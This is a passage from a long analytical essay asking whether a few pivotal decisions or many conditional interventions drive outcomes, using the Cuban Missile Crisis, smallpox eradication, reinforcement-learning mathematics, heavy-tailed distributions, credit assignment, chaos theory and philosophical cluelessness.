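# Do a few pivotal decisions shape outcomes more than many small conditional interventions?

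## What the question asks

Historians, public health officials and philosophers disagree about whether a few decisions determine most of a large outcome or whether it comes mainly from many small corrections, each made in response to the situation at the time. Two cases from the 1960s provide exact terms for discussing the dispute.

On 20 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy met his advisers to decide how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wanted a naval blockade followed by negotiation. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an air strike, and thought this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets hid them. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), McNamara objected that the strike would take 800 sorties, kill several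 thousand Russians and perhaps escalate to general war. Kennedy chose the blockade, but he could easily have chosen otherwise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that he favoured air strikes at first.

The campaign against smallpox in West Africa worked differently. It began in 1967 with mass vaccination, in which mobile teams went from village to village and vaccinated whoever came to a collection point. In the autumn of 1968 the programme, under the American physician William Foege, changed its method (Lane 2006, *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*). Workers now went to markets and schools with pictures of the disease and asked who had seen it. When they found a patient, they isolated that person, vaccinated the person's contacts and watched them for early symptoms, and then vaccinated the contacts' own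 contacts.

Both stories are made up of *decision points*, moments when an agent could have acted in more than one way, including by doing nothing. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* uses a smoking-cessation study as its example. In that study, a decision point comes every two hours of a participant's waking day, and the options are a prompt to try an easy self-control strategy, a prompt to try a harder one, and no prompt.

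A *pivotal decision* is a single decision whose alternatives have very different expected outcomes. An expected outcome is the average of everything that might follow, weighted by probability. If McNamara was right about escalation, the choice between blockade and strike was pivotal, and it would have been just as pivotal if Kennedy had ordered the strike and avoided escalation by luck.

A *one-off intervention* is an action that the agent takes once and does not adjust afterwards, such as an air strike with no follow-up. A *conditional intervention* is an action that the agent takes only if it observes that a stated condition is met, such as vaccinating a household if someone in it has smallpox. A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each situation, so a set of conditional interventions is a policy.

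These terms separate an intervention's size from its form, while the usual wording of the question pairs "large" with "single" and "small" with "conditional". A one-off intervention can be trivial, and an order to return fire if the enemy shoots down a plane is conditional but could start a war.

### Three readings

The question whether a few decisions matter most has at least three readings:

1. Which past decisions made the difference?
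2. Where would an extra unit of effort do most now?
3. Where would it do most, given what anyone can know now?

People slide between them, and a yes to one does not give a yes to the next.

The total difference a decision makes is separate from the difference one more unit of effort on it would make, and the second can be close to zero even when the first is enormous. Suppose the choice of a blockade settled the missile crisis. To establish this, a historian has to say what would have happened under the alternative, which is so hard that students of political leadership look for natural experiments, in which chance removes one leader and spares another. But even a firm answer would not show that more effort on the decision would have helped. The JFK Library minutes list twenty-one people in the room besides the President, and one more adviser would probably have changed very little.

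There is an even wider gap between where effort would do the most and where anyone could know this. One week after that meeting, on the night of 27 October, the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, surfaced to charge its batteries. American ships and planes surrounded it with searchlights and warning fire. The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, gives an account based on an interview with Ryurik Ketov. In this account, the captain believed that war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment briefly blocked the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed the captain. Ketov commanded a different submarine and did not witness any of this, and Arkhipov's only known public statement leaves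 out his own part. The details are therefore uncertain, including how much Arkhipov and the blocked stairway each helped to prevent a launch.

If the story is roughly right, a little extra effort on that conning tower would have mattered more than almost anything else anyone could have done that night. But nobody in Washington could have directed effort there, because the Americans did not know how close the captain had come. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to keep the story quiet for almost 40 years. Kennedy and his advisers did, however, discuss the Soviet submarines during the crisis, along with the navy's procedure for signalling to them with practice depth charges. Taking care over that procedure would have improved the odds in every such encounter, without anyone having to know which one would be dangerous.

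The distinction between pivotal decisions and conditional interventions is often confused with the one between "broad" and "narrow" interventions. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?*, identified six distinctions that "broad" and "narrow" can refer to, including whether the path from action to result is long or short, whether there are many paths or few, and whether the plan works in many possible futures or only one. None of these is the same as the distinction between pivotal and conditional. For example, a campaign to win one close vote is narrow in most of Wiblin's senses, but it may consist entirely of small responses to the latest polls.

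### The gain as a sum over decisions

There is an exact way to divide the effect of a policy among the decisions that make it up. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act from rewards. Let P be the usual policy and Q the one that replaces it. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what researchers now call the performance difference lemma: the gain from replacing P by Q equals the expected sum, over the situations met under Q, of the advantage of each action Q takes, measured against P. They stated it for processes with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. For a fixed number of decisions Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a simpler form:

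$$V^{Q}(s_0) - V^{P}(s_0) \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\,A^{P}_{t}(s_t, a_t)\,\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting situation. $V^{P}(s_0)$ is the expected outcome from there if P makes every choice, and $V^{Q}(s_0)$ is the same for Q, so the left side is the gain. $H$ is the number of decision points, and $t$ counts them from zero. $s_t$ is the situation at decision point $t$, and $a_t$ is the action Q takes in it. $\mathbb{E}_{Q}$ is the average over all the ways events could unfold if Q makes every choice. The *advantage* $A^{P}_{t}(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected outcome if the agent takes action $a_t$ now and P makes all later choices, minus the expected outcome if P makes this choice too.

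To prove the formula, we follow one course of events under Q and, at every decision point, forecast the outcome assuming P takes over from there. The first forecast is $V^{P}(s_0)$. The last is the actual outcome, because nothing is left to predict. The actual outcome minus the first forecast is therefore the sum of the changes in the forecast along the way. The average change from one decision point to the next, given the situation and the action, is the advantage of that action. Averaging over all courses of events gives the formula.

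The advantages are all relative to P, but they must be summed along Q's path because actions change which situations come up. Suppose a vault opens only if someone turns two keys, one after the other. P turns neither and Q turns both. An open vault is worth 1 and a closed one 0, so the gain is 1. Along P's path, turning the first key achieves nothing because P won't turn the second, and turning the second achieves nothing because the first hasn't been turned. The advantages along that path add up to 0. Along Q's path, turning the first key still adds 0, but the second decision comes up with the first key already turned, so turning the second adds 1 and the sum equals the gain.

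Kakade and Langford call the problem a measure mismatch. Averaging over the situations that arise under P is accurate for a very slight shift towards Q but can be badly wrong for a complete replacement, because the large advantages may be in situations that P hardly ever reaches. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a row of fifty situations where two of the three actions lead back and one leads forward. If it acts at random, it needs about $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal, and until then it learns nothing about the goal's value. Smallpox workers faced a mild version of the same problem. By Lane's figures, official reports in Nigeria caught only about 5% of cases, so under the old system a team would seldom have reached a fresh case early enough to protect the contacts. A good procedure for fresh cases would therefore have looked less valuable than it was.

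The lemma gives the total gain exactly, but how it divides that gain among the steps depends on their order and on what P would have done. In the vault example, all of the gain falls on the second key, although the first was equally necessary. If P instead turned each key half the time, the first turn would have an advantage of 0.25 and the second 0.50. The total would be 0.75, since P would open the vault a quarter of the time anyway.

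The advantage from a pivotal decision is zero if P would have made the same choice, however terrible the alternative. For example, if any plausible president in 1962 would have ended up with a blockade, the choice would still have been pivotal, but it would explain none of the difference between Kennedy and the others.

### Ten decisions

Suppose a project involves ten decisions and has a 40% chance of success under P and a 70% chance under Q, so the gain is 0.30. Here are two ways this gain could arise.

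| | Largest decision | Each of the other nine | Total gain | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large decision | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Ten equal decisions | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 10% |

The last column is a measure of *concentration*, the share of a total effect that comes from the few largest decisions. Someone comparing only the two success rates could not tell the rows apart, yet they call for different behaviour. An adviser with time for a single decision could secure 0.21 in the concentrated case, provided that the large decision comes first, and would have to leave only 0.09 behind. In the even case the same adviser gets 0.03. (If the large decision comes late, the figure can change, because Q's earlier actions helped to produce the situation in which it arises.)

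These numbers are averages, so they don't show how much each decision matters in a particular course of events. If each of the ten equal decisions is a response to an emergency that has a one in ten chance of occurring, independently of the others, and the right response is worth 0.30 when the emergency occurs, then each decision contributes 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 on average, as in the table. But there is about a 39% chance that exactly one emergency occurs. A historian looking back on such a case would be right to attribute the whole effect to a single decision, even though a planner looking ahead would have been right to consider all ten preparations equally important.

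Concentration also depends on what counts as one decision. Counting five of the ten equal decisions as one campaign raises the largest item's share of the gain from 10% to 50%, even though the decisions and their effects are the same, so a figure for concentration means little unless readers know what was counted as one decision. Wiblin had the same problem with causal diagrams. He suggested treating anything less than 99% likely to happen as a separate step, but conceded that this too was somewhat arbitrary.

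### When one decision adopts a rule

The choice of units matters most where a single decision puts a conditional rule in place. Foege and his colleagues changed strategy once, in the autumn of 1968, but the new strategy consisted of many searches, isolations and vaccinations. Depending on the unit, its success was due to one decision or to thousands.

Under the lemma, the answer depends on the policy P. If P is "carry out whatever strategy is in force", the change of strategy has all the advantage and the later village visits have none, because P would have made them too. If P is "keep vaccinating everyone, whatever headquarters has announced", the announcement has no advantage and the gain comes from the visits. Both accounts are correct and add up to the same total. Which is more useful depends on whether field workers could be relied on to carry out the announced strategy.

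Kennedy's blockade was somewhat similar. He told the meeting that with a blockade on Sunday, the government would know by Monday or Tuesday whether work on the missiles had stopped, and would be better placed to choose its next move. He also ordered preparations for an air strike. He was largely choosing to observe and then decide again, so the most famous single decision of the crisis was also a decision to act conditionally.

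Rules do not always bind the people who adopt them, though. The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) record that on 23 October Kennedy approved a contingency plan for attacks on American U-2 reconnaissance planes. Under the plan, his advisers were expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the most likely missile site if the evidence of hostile action was clear. Four days later a Soviet-supplied missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. General Taylor reminded Kennedy of what he had agreed to, according to the History News Network account of the discussion. Kennedy put off the decision on returning fire until the next day. Everyone knew what to expect under the plan, but in its one important application Kennedy still had to decide whether to follow it, and he chose not to.

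## When the largest few effects outweigh all the rest

The effects in the ten-decision example were arbitrary, so the largest decision could account for 70% of the gain or 10%. In real cases, how much of the gain comes from the largest few decisions depends on how fast effects become rare as they get larger.

The usual model for effects that become rarer only slowly as they get larger is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found that the richest 20% of Italians controlled 80% of the property. In this distribution, the proportion of cases larger than $x$ is $(m/x)^a$, where $m$ is the smallest possible size and $a$ is the exponent. Each doubling of size makes cases $2^a$ times rarer. If $a$ is 1.2, effects of 2 to 4 units are twice as large as those of 1 to 2 units but about 2.3 times as rare, so their total is about 87% of the smaller ones' total. The total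 for effects of 4 to 8 units is about 87% of that, and so on, so much of the overall total comes from the far tail. If $a$ is 3, each range's total is only a quarter of the previous one's.

For $a$ greater than 1, the effects above $x$ make up a fraction $p = (m/x)^a$ of the cases and $(m/x)^{a-1}$ of the total. Eliminating $x$ gives the share of the total that the top fraction $p$ holds:

$$\text{share} = p^{\,1 - 1/a}$$

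The top 1% of effects account for about 46% of the total at $a = 1.2$ and about 5% at $a = 3$. The top 20% account for 80%, as in Pareto's rule, when the exponent $a$ is about 1.16. The distributions at $a = 1.2$ and $a = 3$ are both *heavy-tailed*, meaning that large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, so knowing that a distribution is heavy-tailed isn't enough to tell whether a few effects dominate.

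The share of the single largest effect also depends on how many effects there are. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, reviews the proven results for independent draws from one distribution. As the number of terms grows, the largest term's share shrinks to zero with probability one if and only if the mean is finite. A Pareto distribution has a finite mean when $a$ is greater than 1, but the share may still shrink very slowly. Putting $p = 1/n$ in the formula gives the rough rate for $n$ terms. Cutting the largest term's share to a tenth of its value takes about 32 times as many terms at $a = 3$ and a million times as many at $a = 1.2$.

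If $a$ is below 1, the mean is infinite and the largest term keeps a substantial share of the total however many terms there are. That share varies between sets of draws, but the average ratio of the total to its largest term approaches $1/(1-a)$ as the number of terms grows. At $a = 0.5$, the limiting average is 2. No real effect has an infinite mean, since the number of lives that can be saved is finite, but a distribution can behave as if it had one over the range anyone will observe.

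### One huge term or many fairly large ones

In *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions*, a chapter of their textbook *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022) name two ways an unusually large total can arise. Under the *catastrophe principle*, one term is huge and the others are ordinary, though a catastrophe in this sense can be a good thing. Under the *conspiracy principle*, many terms are all somewhat larger than usual. In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman illustrates both by imagining a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, many of them are probably just over six feet tall. If they have 1,025,000 Instagram followers between them, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million.

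The same contrast appears with only two terms. Suppose two independent quantities average 1 each and happen to add up to 10. If their distribution is heavy-tailed, one is probably close to 10 and the other small, whereas if it is light-tailed, both are probably close to 5. Every split is equally likely under the exponential distribution, which lies on the border between the two types. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2015) gives one exception, a light-tailed distribution that also produces one big term.

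For a large class of heavy-tailed distributions, including the Pareto, the catastrophe principle has an exact form. The probability that $n$ terms add up to more than some very high level $t$ is close to $n$ times the probability that one term exceeds $t$ alone:

$$\Pr(X_1 + \dots + X_n > t) \;\approx\; n \,\Pr(X_1 > t)$$

Such a total almost always comes from a single large term. The remaining terms then look like ordinary draws, according to a theorem of Armendáriz and Loulakis that is the starting point of *Probabilities of large values for sums of i.i.d. non-negative random variables* (2021).

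At $a = 3$, the top 1% of effects make up only about 5% of the total, but a sufficiently extreme total will still usually come mostly from one effect. Someone who studied only great wars and great fortunes could therefore conclude that single causes dominate everywhere, when they may dominate only in the cases that become famous. The theorems also assume that effects are independent, but decisions in one course of events seldom are, because each one changes which others come up.

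### Why credit does not add up

Near a threshold, effects don't simply add together as they have so far. Suppose a committee of nine passes a measure by five votes to four. If any one of the five had voted the other way, the measure would have failed, so each can claim the whole result and the claims add up to 500%. If the vote is six to three, no single member made a difference, so the claims add up to zero.

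These claims are *counterfactual credit*, the actual outcome minus what the outcome would have been without the person's contribution. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that the *Shapley value*, a measure from cooperative game theory, handles such cases better. A person's Shapley value is the average difference they make on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. The values always add up to the total the contributors produce together. The performance difference lemma also counts every gain once, but it uses only the order in which the decisions actually came up.

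Suppose a committee has three members, Ann, Ben and Carl, and a measure needs two votes to pass, with passing worth 1. If all three vote for it, no single vote was necessary, so everyone's counterfactual credit is 0. The Shapley value averages each member's contribution over the six orders in which they could join. The second to join makes the measure pass, and each member is second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third. If Carl votes against, Ann's and Ben's votes were both necessary. Each then has a Shapley value of a half but a counterfactual credit of 1, so their counterfactual credits add up to 2.

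Now suppose all three vote in favour, but Ann and Ben's party decides how they vote. If we count the party's choice as one decision, it was enough by itself and gets all the credit under either measure. Carl's Shapley value falls from a third to zero, although he voted as before. Splitting a decision makes credit less concentrated. Suppose instead that Carl votes against, and Ann has to decide first to attend and then to vote in favour. Her two decisions and Ben's vote are all necessary, so each gets a third of the credit.

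| Vote and what counts as one decision | Counterfactual credits | Their sum | Shapley values | Largest Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0, each vote | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 33% |
| 3–0, Ann and Ben merged | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 100% |
| 2–1, each vote | 1, 1 | 2 | ½, ½ | 50% |
| 2–1, Ann's decision split | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 33% |

In the ten-decision example, merging five decisions only added their shares together, but here merging also changes everyone else's share. Splitting Ann's decision raises her combined credit from a half to two thirds and reduces Ben's. A historian who describes one participant's choices in more detail than the others' will therefore tend to give that participant more credit.

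*Shapley values an introductory example* acknowledges that there is no mathematically correct way to assign credit. But someone choosing what to do can go wrong by maximising a Shapley value. Suppose another donor has already paid for half of a project worth 12, and your money could either complete it or fund a separate project worth 8. Completing the first project gives you a Shapley value of only 6, but it adds 12 to the world, while the separate project adds 8. The counterfactual comparison gives the right answer here because the other donor's choice is already fixed.

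### Does impact follow a power law?

The concentration of impact in a few actions has been debated at length on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many of the movement's members believe that the impact of actions follows a *power law*, with a Pareto tail. *All moral decisions in life are on a heavy-tailed distribution*, an essay on the forum, argues that a few life choices, such as choosing a career, may matter a thousand times more than many others, so people should worry less about whether to take a train or a plane on a given trip.

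The evidence comes mostly from comparisons of cost-effectiveness. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* (2021) estimated that the best interventions in education, health and climate change are a hundred to almost a thousand times as cost-effective as the worst. *Charity cost effectiveness really does follow a power law* fitted a Pareto distribution to 93 global health interventions from *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work that estimates how much healthy life each intervention buys per dollar. The distribution fitted well, with an exponent of 1.11. By the share formula, the top 1% of interventions would then account for about 63% of the total.

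That figure is sensitive to errors in the estimates, which make the tail look heavier than it is. A simulation in the same post added random errors to data with a known exponent. If the estimates are typically off by 50%, an observed exponent of 1.11 corresponds to a true exponent of about 1.15, and the share of the top 1% is 55%. If they are off by 100%, the true exponent is about 1.8 and the share is 13%.

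The data also fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* (Daniel, 2019) quotes a similar finding that supposed power laws in wars, cities, books and scientific citations could equally well be lognormal. Lognormal distributions tend to arise when many independent factors multiply together. They always have a finite mean but can still be very concentrated. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the top 1% hold about 37% of the total.

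Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, objected that the heavy-tail hypothesis usually covers only the good that interventions do, although harm may have a heavy tail too. Harm also makes concentration harder to measure. If one decision does 100 units of good, another does 90 units of harm and nothing else has any effect, the net effect is 10 units and the first decision's share of it is 1,000%. Any measure of concentration therefore has to treat benefits and harms separately or add their absolute values.

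Weiler (2024), in *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, denied that impact belongs to individuals at all. A polio vaccine does little good without governments, health workers and willing patients. Congress, other countries and the ideas of the time limit what an American president can do. Parents, teachers and friends also shape the person who acts. Weiler suspected that dividing the credit among all these people would leave no one with a share orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

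Jeff Kaufman replied by comparing two people with equally unimportant jobs, one who gives $100,000 a year to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell and one who gives $1,000. He argued that the first surely does a hundred times as much good. Weiler agreed, and two weeks after publication she added an appendix tentatively accepting that counterfactual impact follows a power law in some kinds of decision. But she still doubted that the larger donor's impact would be so much greater if others shared the credit, since more people had probably helped that donor become able and willing to give so much.

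The disagreement then depends on whether the number of contributors grows in proportion to the impact. If a vaccine did a thousand times as much good as a village clinic and had a thousand times as many contributors, each person's share of the credit would be the same for both. If it had only ten times as many, each of its contributors would still get a hundred times the credit. Nobody in the discussion had figures for this. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, guessed that sharing credit would flatten the distribution somewhat but leave the power law roughly intact. He estimated that, among people trying to do good, someone at the 99.99th percentile has somewhere between a hundred and ten thousand times the impact of the median person. He also pointed out that some people can have far more impact than others without a handful accounting for most of the total, just as a few people earn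 enormous incomes but not most of the income.

Cotton-Barratt thought a better reason for doubt was that impact is more unequal in hindsight than in advance, as in the earlier example of the ten possible emergencies. He thought this weakened the argument for seeking out exceptional opportunities but did not defeat it, and even an option only twice as good in expectation is worth some trouble to find.

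### Projects and moments

Even if projects differ as much as the power-law camp believes, a few moments need not decide how any of them turns out. Kaufman's larger donor does a hundred times as much good by buying a hundred times as many of the same things. If the money goes on bed nets, no single net needs to matter more than another. The 93 health interventions are also whole programmes, and the top-ranked one could consist of thousands of small, equally useful visits, as the smallpox teams' work largely did. A mediocre programme might owe its whole effect to one close vote in a legislature.

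Large variation between projects makes the choice of project important for a donor who would otherwise have picked a typical one. But that variation is evidence only about the options at one decision point. *All moral decisions in life are on a heavy-tailed distribution* needs evidence about differences between decision points, and most of its examples instead compare health interventions, incomes or world problems. Only its comparison of carbon emissions from lifestyle choices, where having one fewer child reduces emissions by far the most, is about separate decisions in one life. Measuring how much the decisions within a project differ in their effects would require keeping the project the same and changing one decision at a time.

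## How one decision can have a large and lasting effect

Some decisions, such as an order to bomb a country, have large effects from the start. A small decision can have a large effect only if something amplifies it, and even a large effect will fade unless something makes it persist.

### Amplification

The best-understood kind of amplification is *chaos*. Exact rules determine how a chaotic system behaves, but nearly any two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different behaviour, which never settles into a repeating pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos*, research on chaos took off after Edward Lorenz found this sensitivity in a weather model in 1963. In the popular illustration, a butterfly flaps its wings in Argentina and causes a tornado in Texas three weeks later.

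The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast small differences grow. Hypertextbook's *Measuring Chaos* defines it as the average exponential rate at which two paths that start close together move apart. For a rule $f$ that turns each value $x_i$ into the next, it is

$$\lambda = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ln |f'(x_i)|$$

Here $f'(x_i)$ is the slope of $f$ at $x_i$, the factor by which one step stretches a tiny gap between two values. The exponent is the average of the logarithms of these factors. If it is positive, the gap grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per step on average.

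A standard example is the logistic map $f(x) = 4x(1-x)$, which turns any number between 0 and 1 into another. *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives its Lyapunov exponent as $\ln 2$ for almost all starting values, so a small gap doubles on average at each step. Writing $x$ as $\sin^2\theta$ shows why: $4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2 2\theta$, so each step doubles the angle, and with it any difference between two angles. After twenty steps, a difference of one millionth has grown by a factor of about 1.05 million, to roughly one.

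| Step | Path from 0.3 | Path from 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

The gap in $x$ itself doubles only on average. A step can multiply a small gap by almost 4 if $x$ is near 0 or 1, and it shrinks the gap if $x$ is close to a half. This is why the one-step exponents in *Characteristic distributions of finite-time Lyapunov exponents* range from minus infinity up to $\ln 4$. In the table, the gap grows about 450-fold in the first ten steps, compared with 1,024-fold for ten exact doublings.

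A system can also be unstable at one point and stable everywhere else. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the example of a cone balanced on its tip. A collision with a single air molecule is enough to decide which way the cone falls, but once it lies on its side, such collisions no longer matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count the cone as chaotic, partly because chaos usually requires instability at nearly all points. The cone therefore fits the idea of a few decisive moments better than a chaotic system does, because it has only one such moment.

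### One person kept at home

An epidemic that is only just able to spread is somewhat like the balanced cone. Leon (2026), in *Koopman Representations for Early Outbreak Warning and Minimal Counterfactual Intervention*, simulated one in a population of 500. The people follow fixed routines around a grid of 2,500 cells by day and go home at night. An infected person infects a susceptible person in the same cell whenever the first person's viral load multiplied by the second person's susceptibility exceeds a threshold. Only the setup of the population is random, so Leon could rerun an epidemic with one change and attribute every later difference to that change.

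Leon set the susceptibilities so that the disease was on the border between dying out and spreading. Of 10,200 runs, 4,825 infected at most 2.4% of the population and the other 5,375 infected at least 59%. In one of the large outbreaks, 74.0% of the population caught the disease. When Leon reran it with one person kept at home on day 5, the share fell to 0.6%, or three people.

Leon could identify person 249 only in hindsight. The search covered only runs that had already ended in a major outbreak. For each run, the program simulated the whole epidemic again with one person kept at home on a given day, repeated this for various people and days, and selected the combination that reduced infections the most. Leon does not explain how the candidates were chosen. No health department can rerun a real epidemic. Even with this advantage, the best quarantine found did not prevent the outbreak in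 two of the six published examples. In one of those two, it delayed the peak from day 46 to day 73 but reduced the share infected only from 71% to 69%. The six cases are illustrations, so they do not show how often one quarantine would be enough.

Predicting a major outbreak was much easier than identifying the right person to isolate. Leon also trained a classifier to predict major outbreaks from daily totals, such as the number of people infected. Using data up to day 4, it was about 98% accurate on runs it had not been trained on. An official with those totals would have known before day 5 that an outbreak was probably coming, but not that person 249 was the one to isolate.

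The official might not have needed to forecast how 500 people's paths would cross over the next two months. In two of the four successful examples, the final share infected was 0.2%, or one person in 500. That person must have been the initial patient, so the quarantine prevented the first transmission. Nobody could catch the disease at home in these experiments, so keeping the initial patient at home for the whole illness would have worked just as well. This conditional intervention requires a way to detect the illness in time.

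### Why instability is not enough

If a system is unstable everywhere, almost every act has large effects, so its instability cannot explain why a few decisions matter more than the rest. In the logistic map, for example, a change of one millionth at step 0 greatly alters the path by about step 20, and the same change at step 5 does so by about step 25. A list of the small changes that determined the value at step 100 would therefore include nearly every one made before step 80.

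Instability doesn't provide *steering* either, which means changing an outcome in a direction chosen beforehand. To predict the value at step 20 to within 0.1, a person has to know the starting value to about one part in ten million. For step 40, the requirement is about one part in ten trillion. Someone who knows less than this has no reason to expect a better result from a nudge up than from a nudge down. The advantage of either nudge is then zero, and the choice between them is not pivotal in the sense used here, even though the actual outcomes will be completely different. (Repeated small corrections can control some chaotic systems, because each correction depends on a forecast of only a few steps.)

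Gregory Lewis argued that human conception makes much of history chaotic. Roughly 100 million sperm compete to fertilise an egg, so if a couple delays sex by even a minute, they will probably conceive a different child, who could differ from the first as much as siblings differ from each other. That child then slightly alters other people's days, which changes whom those people conceive, and so on. Lewis thought it likely that none of us would exist if Genghis Khan's parents had waited until the following morning.

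Lewis thought some parts of history were more fragile than others. If Einstein had never lived, someone else would eventually have discovered relativity, but without Dostoyevsky nobody would have written *The Brothers Karamazov*. The broad sequence from hunting and gathering to farming and then industry also seems fairly robust. Lewis concluded that efforts to shape the long-run future need history to be moderately fragile. If rigid laws governed history, our choices would make no difference to it, and if every trivial act changed everything, we could not tell which choices would help. He suggested that political history might be too chaotic to steer while technology was less so, or the other way round.

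A process can be chaotic in its details and still respond predictably on average. Greenhouse gases warm the climate even though nobody can forecast the weather on a given day a year ahead. A vaccination campaign changes the identity of nearly everyone born a few generations later, but it still protects the children it reaches. The ability to steer an outcome therefore depends less on how fragile history is overall than on whether that outcome is sensitive to the chaotic details.

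### Consequences nobody can foresee

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used the same facts to argue against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argued that if almost all the consequences of an act are as hidden as this one, consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right.

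One reply, raised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that the Holocaust may not have depended on Hitler's birth. This could rescue the verdict on the bandit, but only if other people would have produced much the same history. Someone who believes that can hardly also believe that a few individual choices decided it. Dorsey (2012) offered a more general defence in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, arguing that our ignorance of consequences should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. His argument may save consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help people decide what to do.

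In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves tried to show how such a person can choose. She first rejected two ways of playing down the problem. One is the idea, suggested by G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart, that an act's effects fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves's counterexample is helping an old lady across the road, which slightly changes the timing of other people's journeys, and so which children some of them conceive. The number of people whose identity it affects grows with each generation. The other is the idea that the unforeseeable effects cancel out, which they do only partly. If an act has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum will typically be about 100 away from zero, far more than the value of helping someone cross a road.

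Greaves therefore accepted that we cannot know which of two acts will turn out better, but argued that we can still compare their expected consequences. We have no more reason to expect that an unforeseeable effect will follow from helping the old lady and not from walking past than to expect the reverse. The two possibilities get equal probability, so they cancel out when we compare the acts. The foreseeable benefit to the old lady then makes helping her the act with the better expected consequences.

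Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the probability that it is red is one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but much smaller when the options are all the possible colours. Greaves replied that this is much less of a problem for ordinary unforeseeable effects than Lenman supposed. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, had already conceded that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argued that all practical reasoning would collapse without it. I think this argument is enough to justify using the principle for trivial acts, because a person who refused to use it could not even decide which side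 of the bed to get out of.

Greaves thought some decisions were harder because there are reasons to expect good long-term effects and reasons to expect bad ones, so the principle of indifference does not apply. She called this complex cluelessness. Saving many children's lives, for example, may change the size of the future population, and people disagree about whether that would be good. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejected the distinction between simple and complex cases and concluded that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believed. If the distinction is valid, complex cluelessness probably affects large decisions most, because they are the ones with systematic long-term effects to argue about.

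Unforeseeable effects are less of a worry when an act is repeated many times. Suppose an act does 1 unit of foreseeable good and its unforeseeable effects typically amount to 10 units in either direction. The chance that it does good overall is then only a little better than even. But 10,000 such acts do 10,000 units of foreseeable good, while their unforeseeable effects, if independent, typically come to about 1,000 units in either direction. We can therefore be much more confident that the 10,000 acts did good overall than that a single one did. The expected good per act is the same in both cases, however, so this is no reason to prefer many small acts to one large one with the same expected total.

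### How early choices persist

In the logistic map, a nudge affects later values forever, but it soon stops making them consistently higher or lower. A decision can have a lasting effect of a recognisable kind only if something maintains that effect. *Path dependence* is the general term for a lasting influence of earlier events on where a process ends up.

Economists often explain path dependence with *increasing returns*, which occur when an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. For instance, video rental shops stocked more tapes in the format that more customers owned, which gave new customers a reason to buy it too.

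In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Brian Arthur modelled a market with two technologies, A and B. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each sale of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers. Once A is far enough ahead, every later buyer chooses A, even those who naturally prefer B. Arthur showed that one technology or the other is certain to take over the market this way eventually, which he called lock-in.

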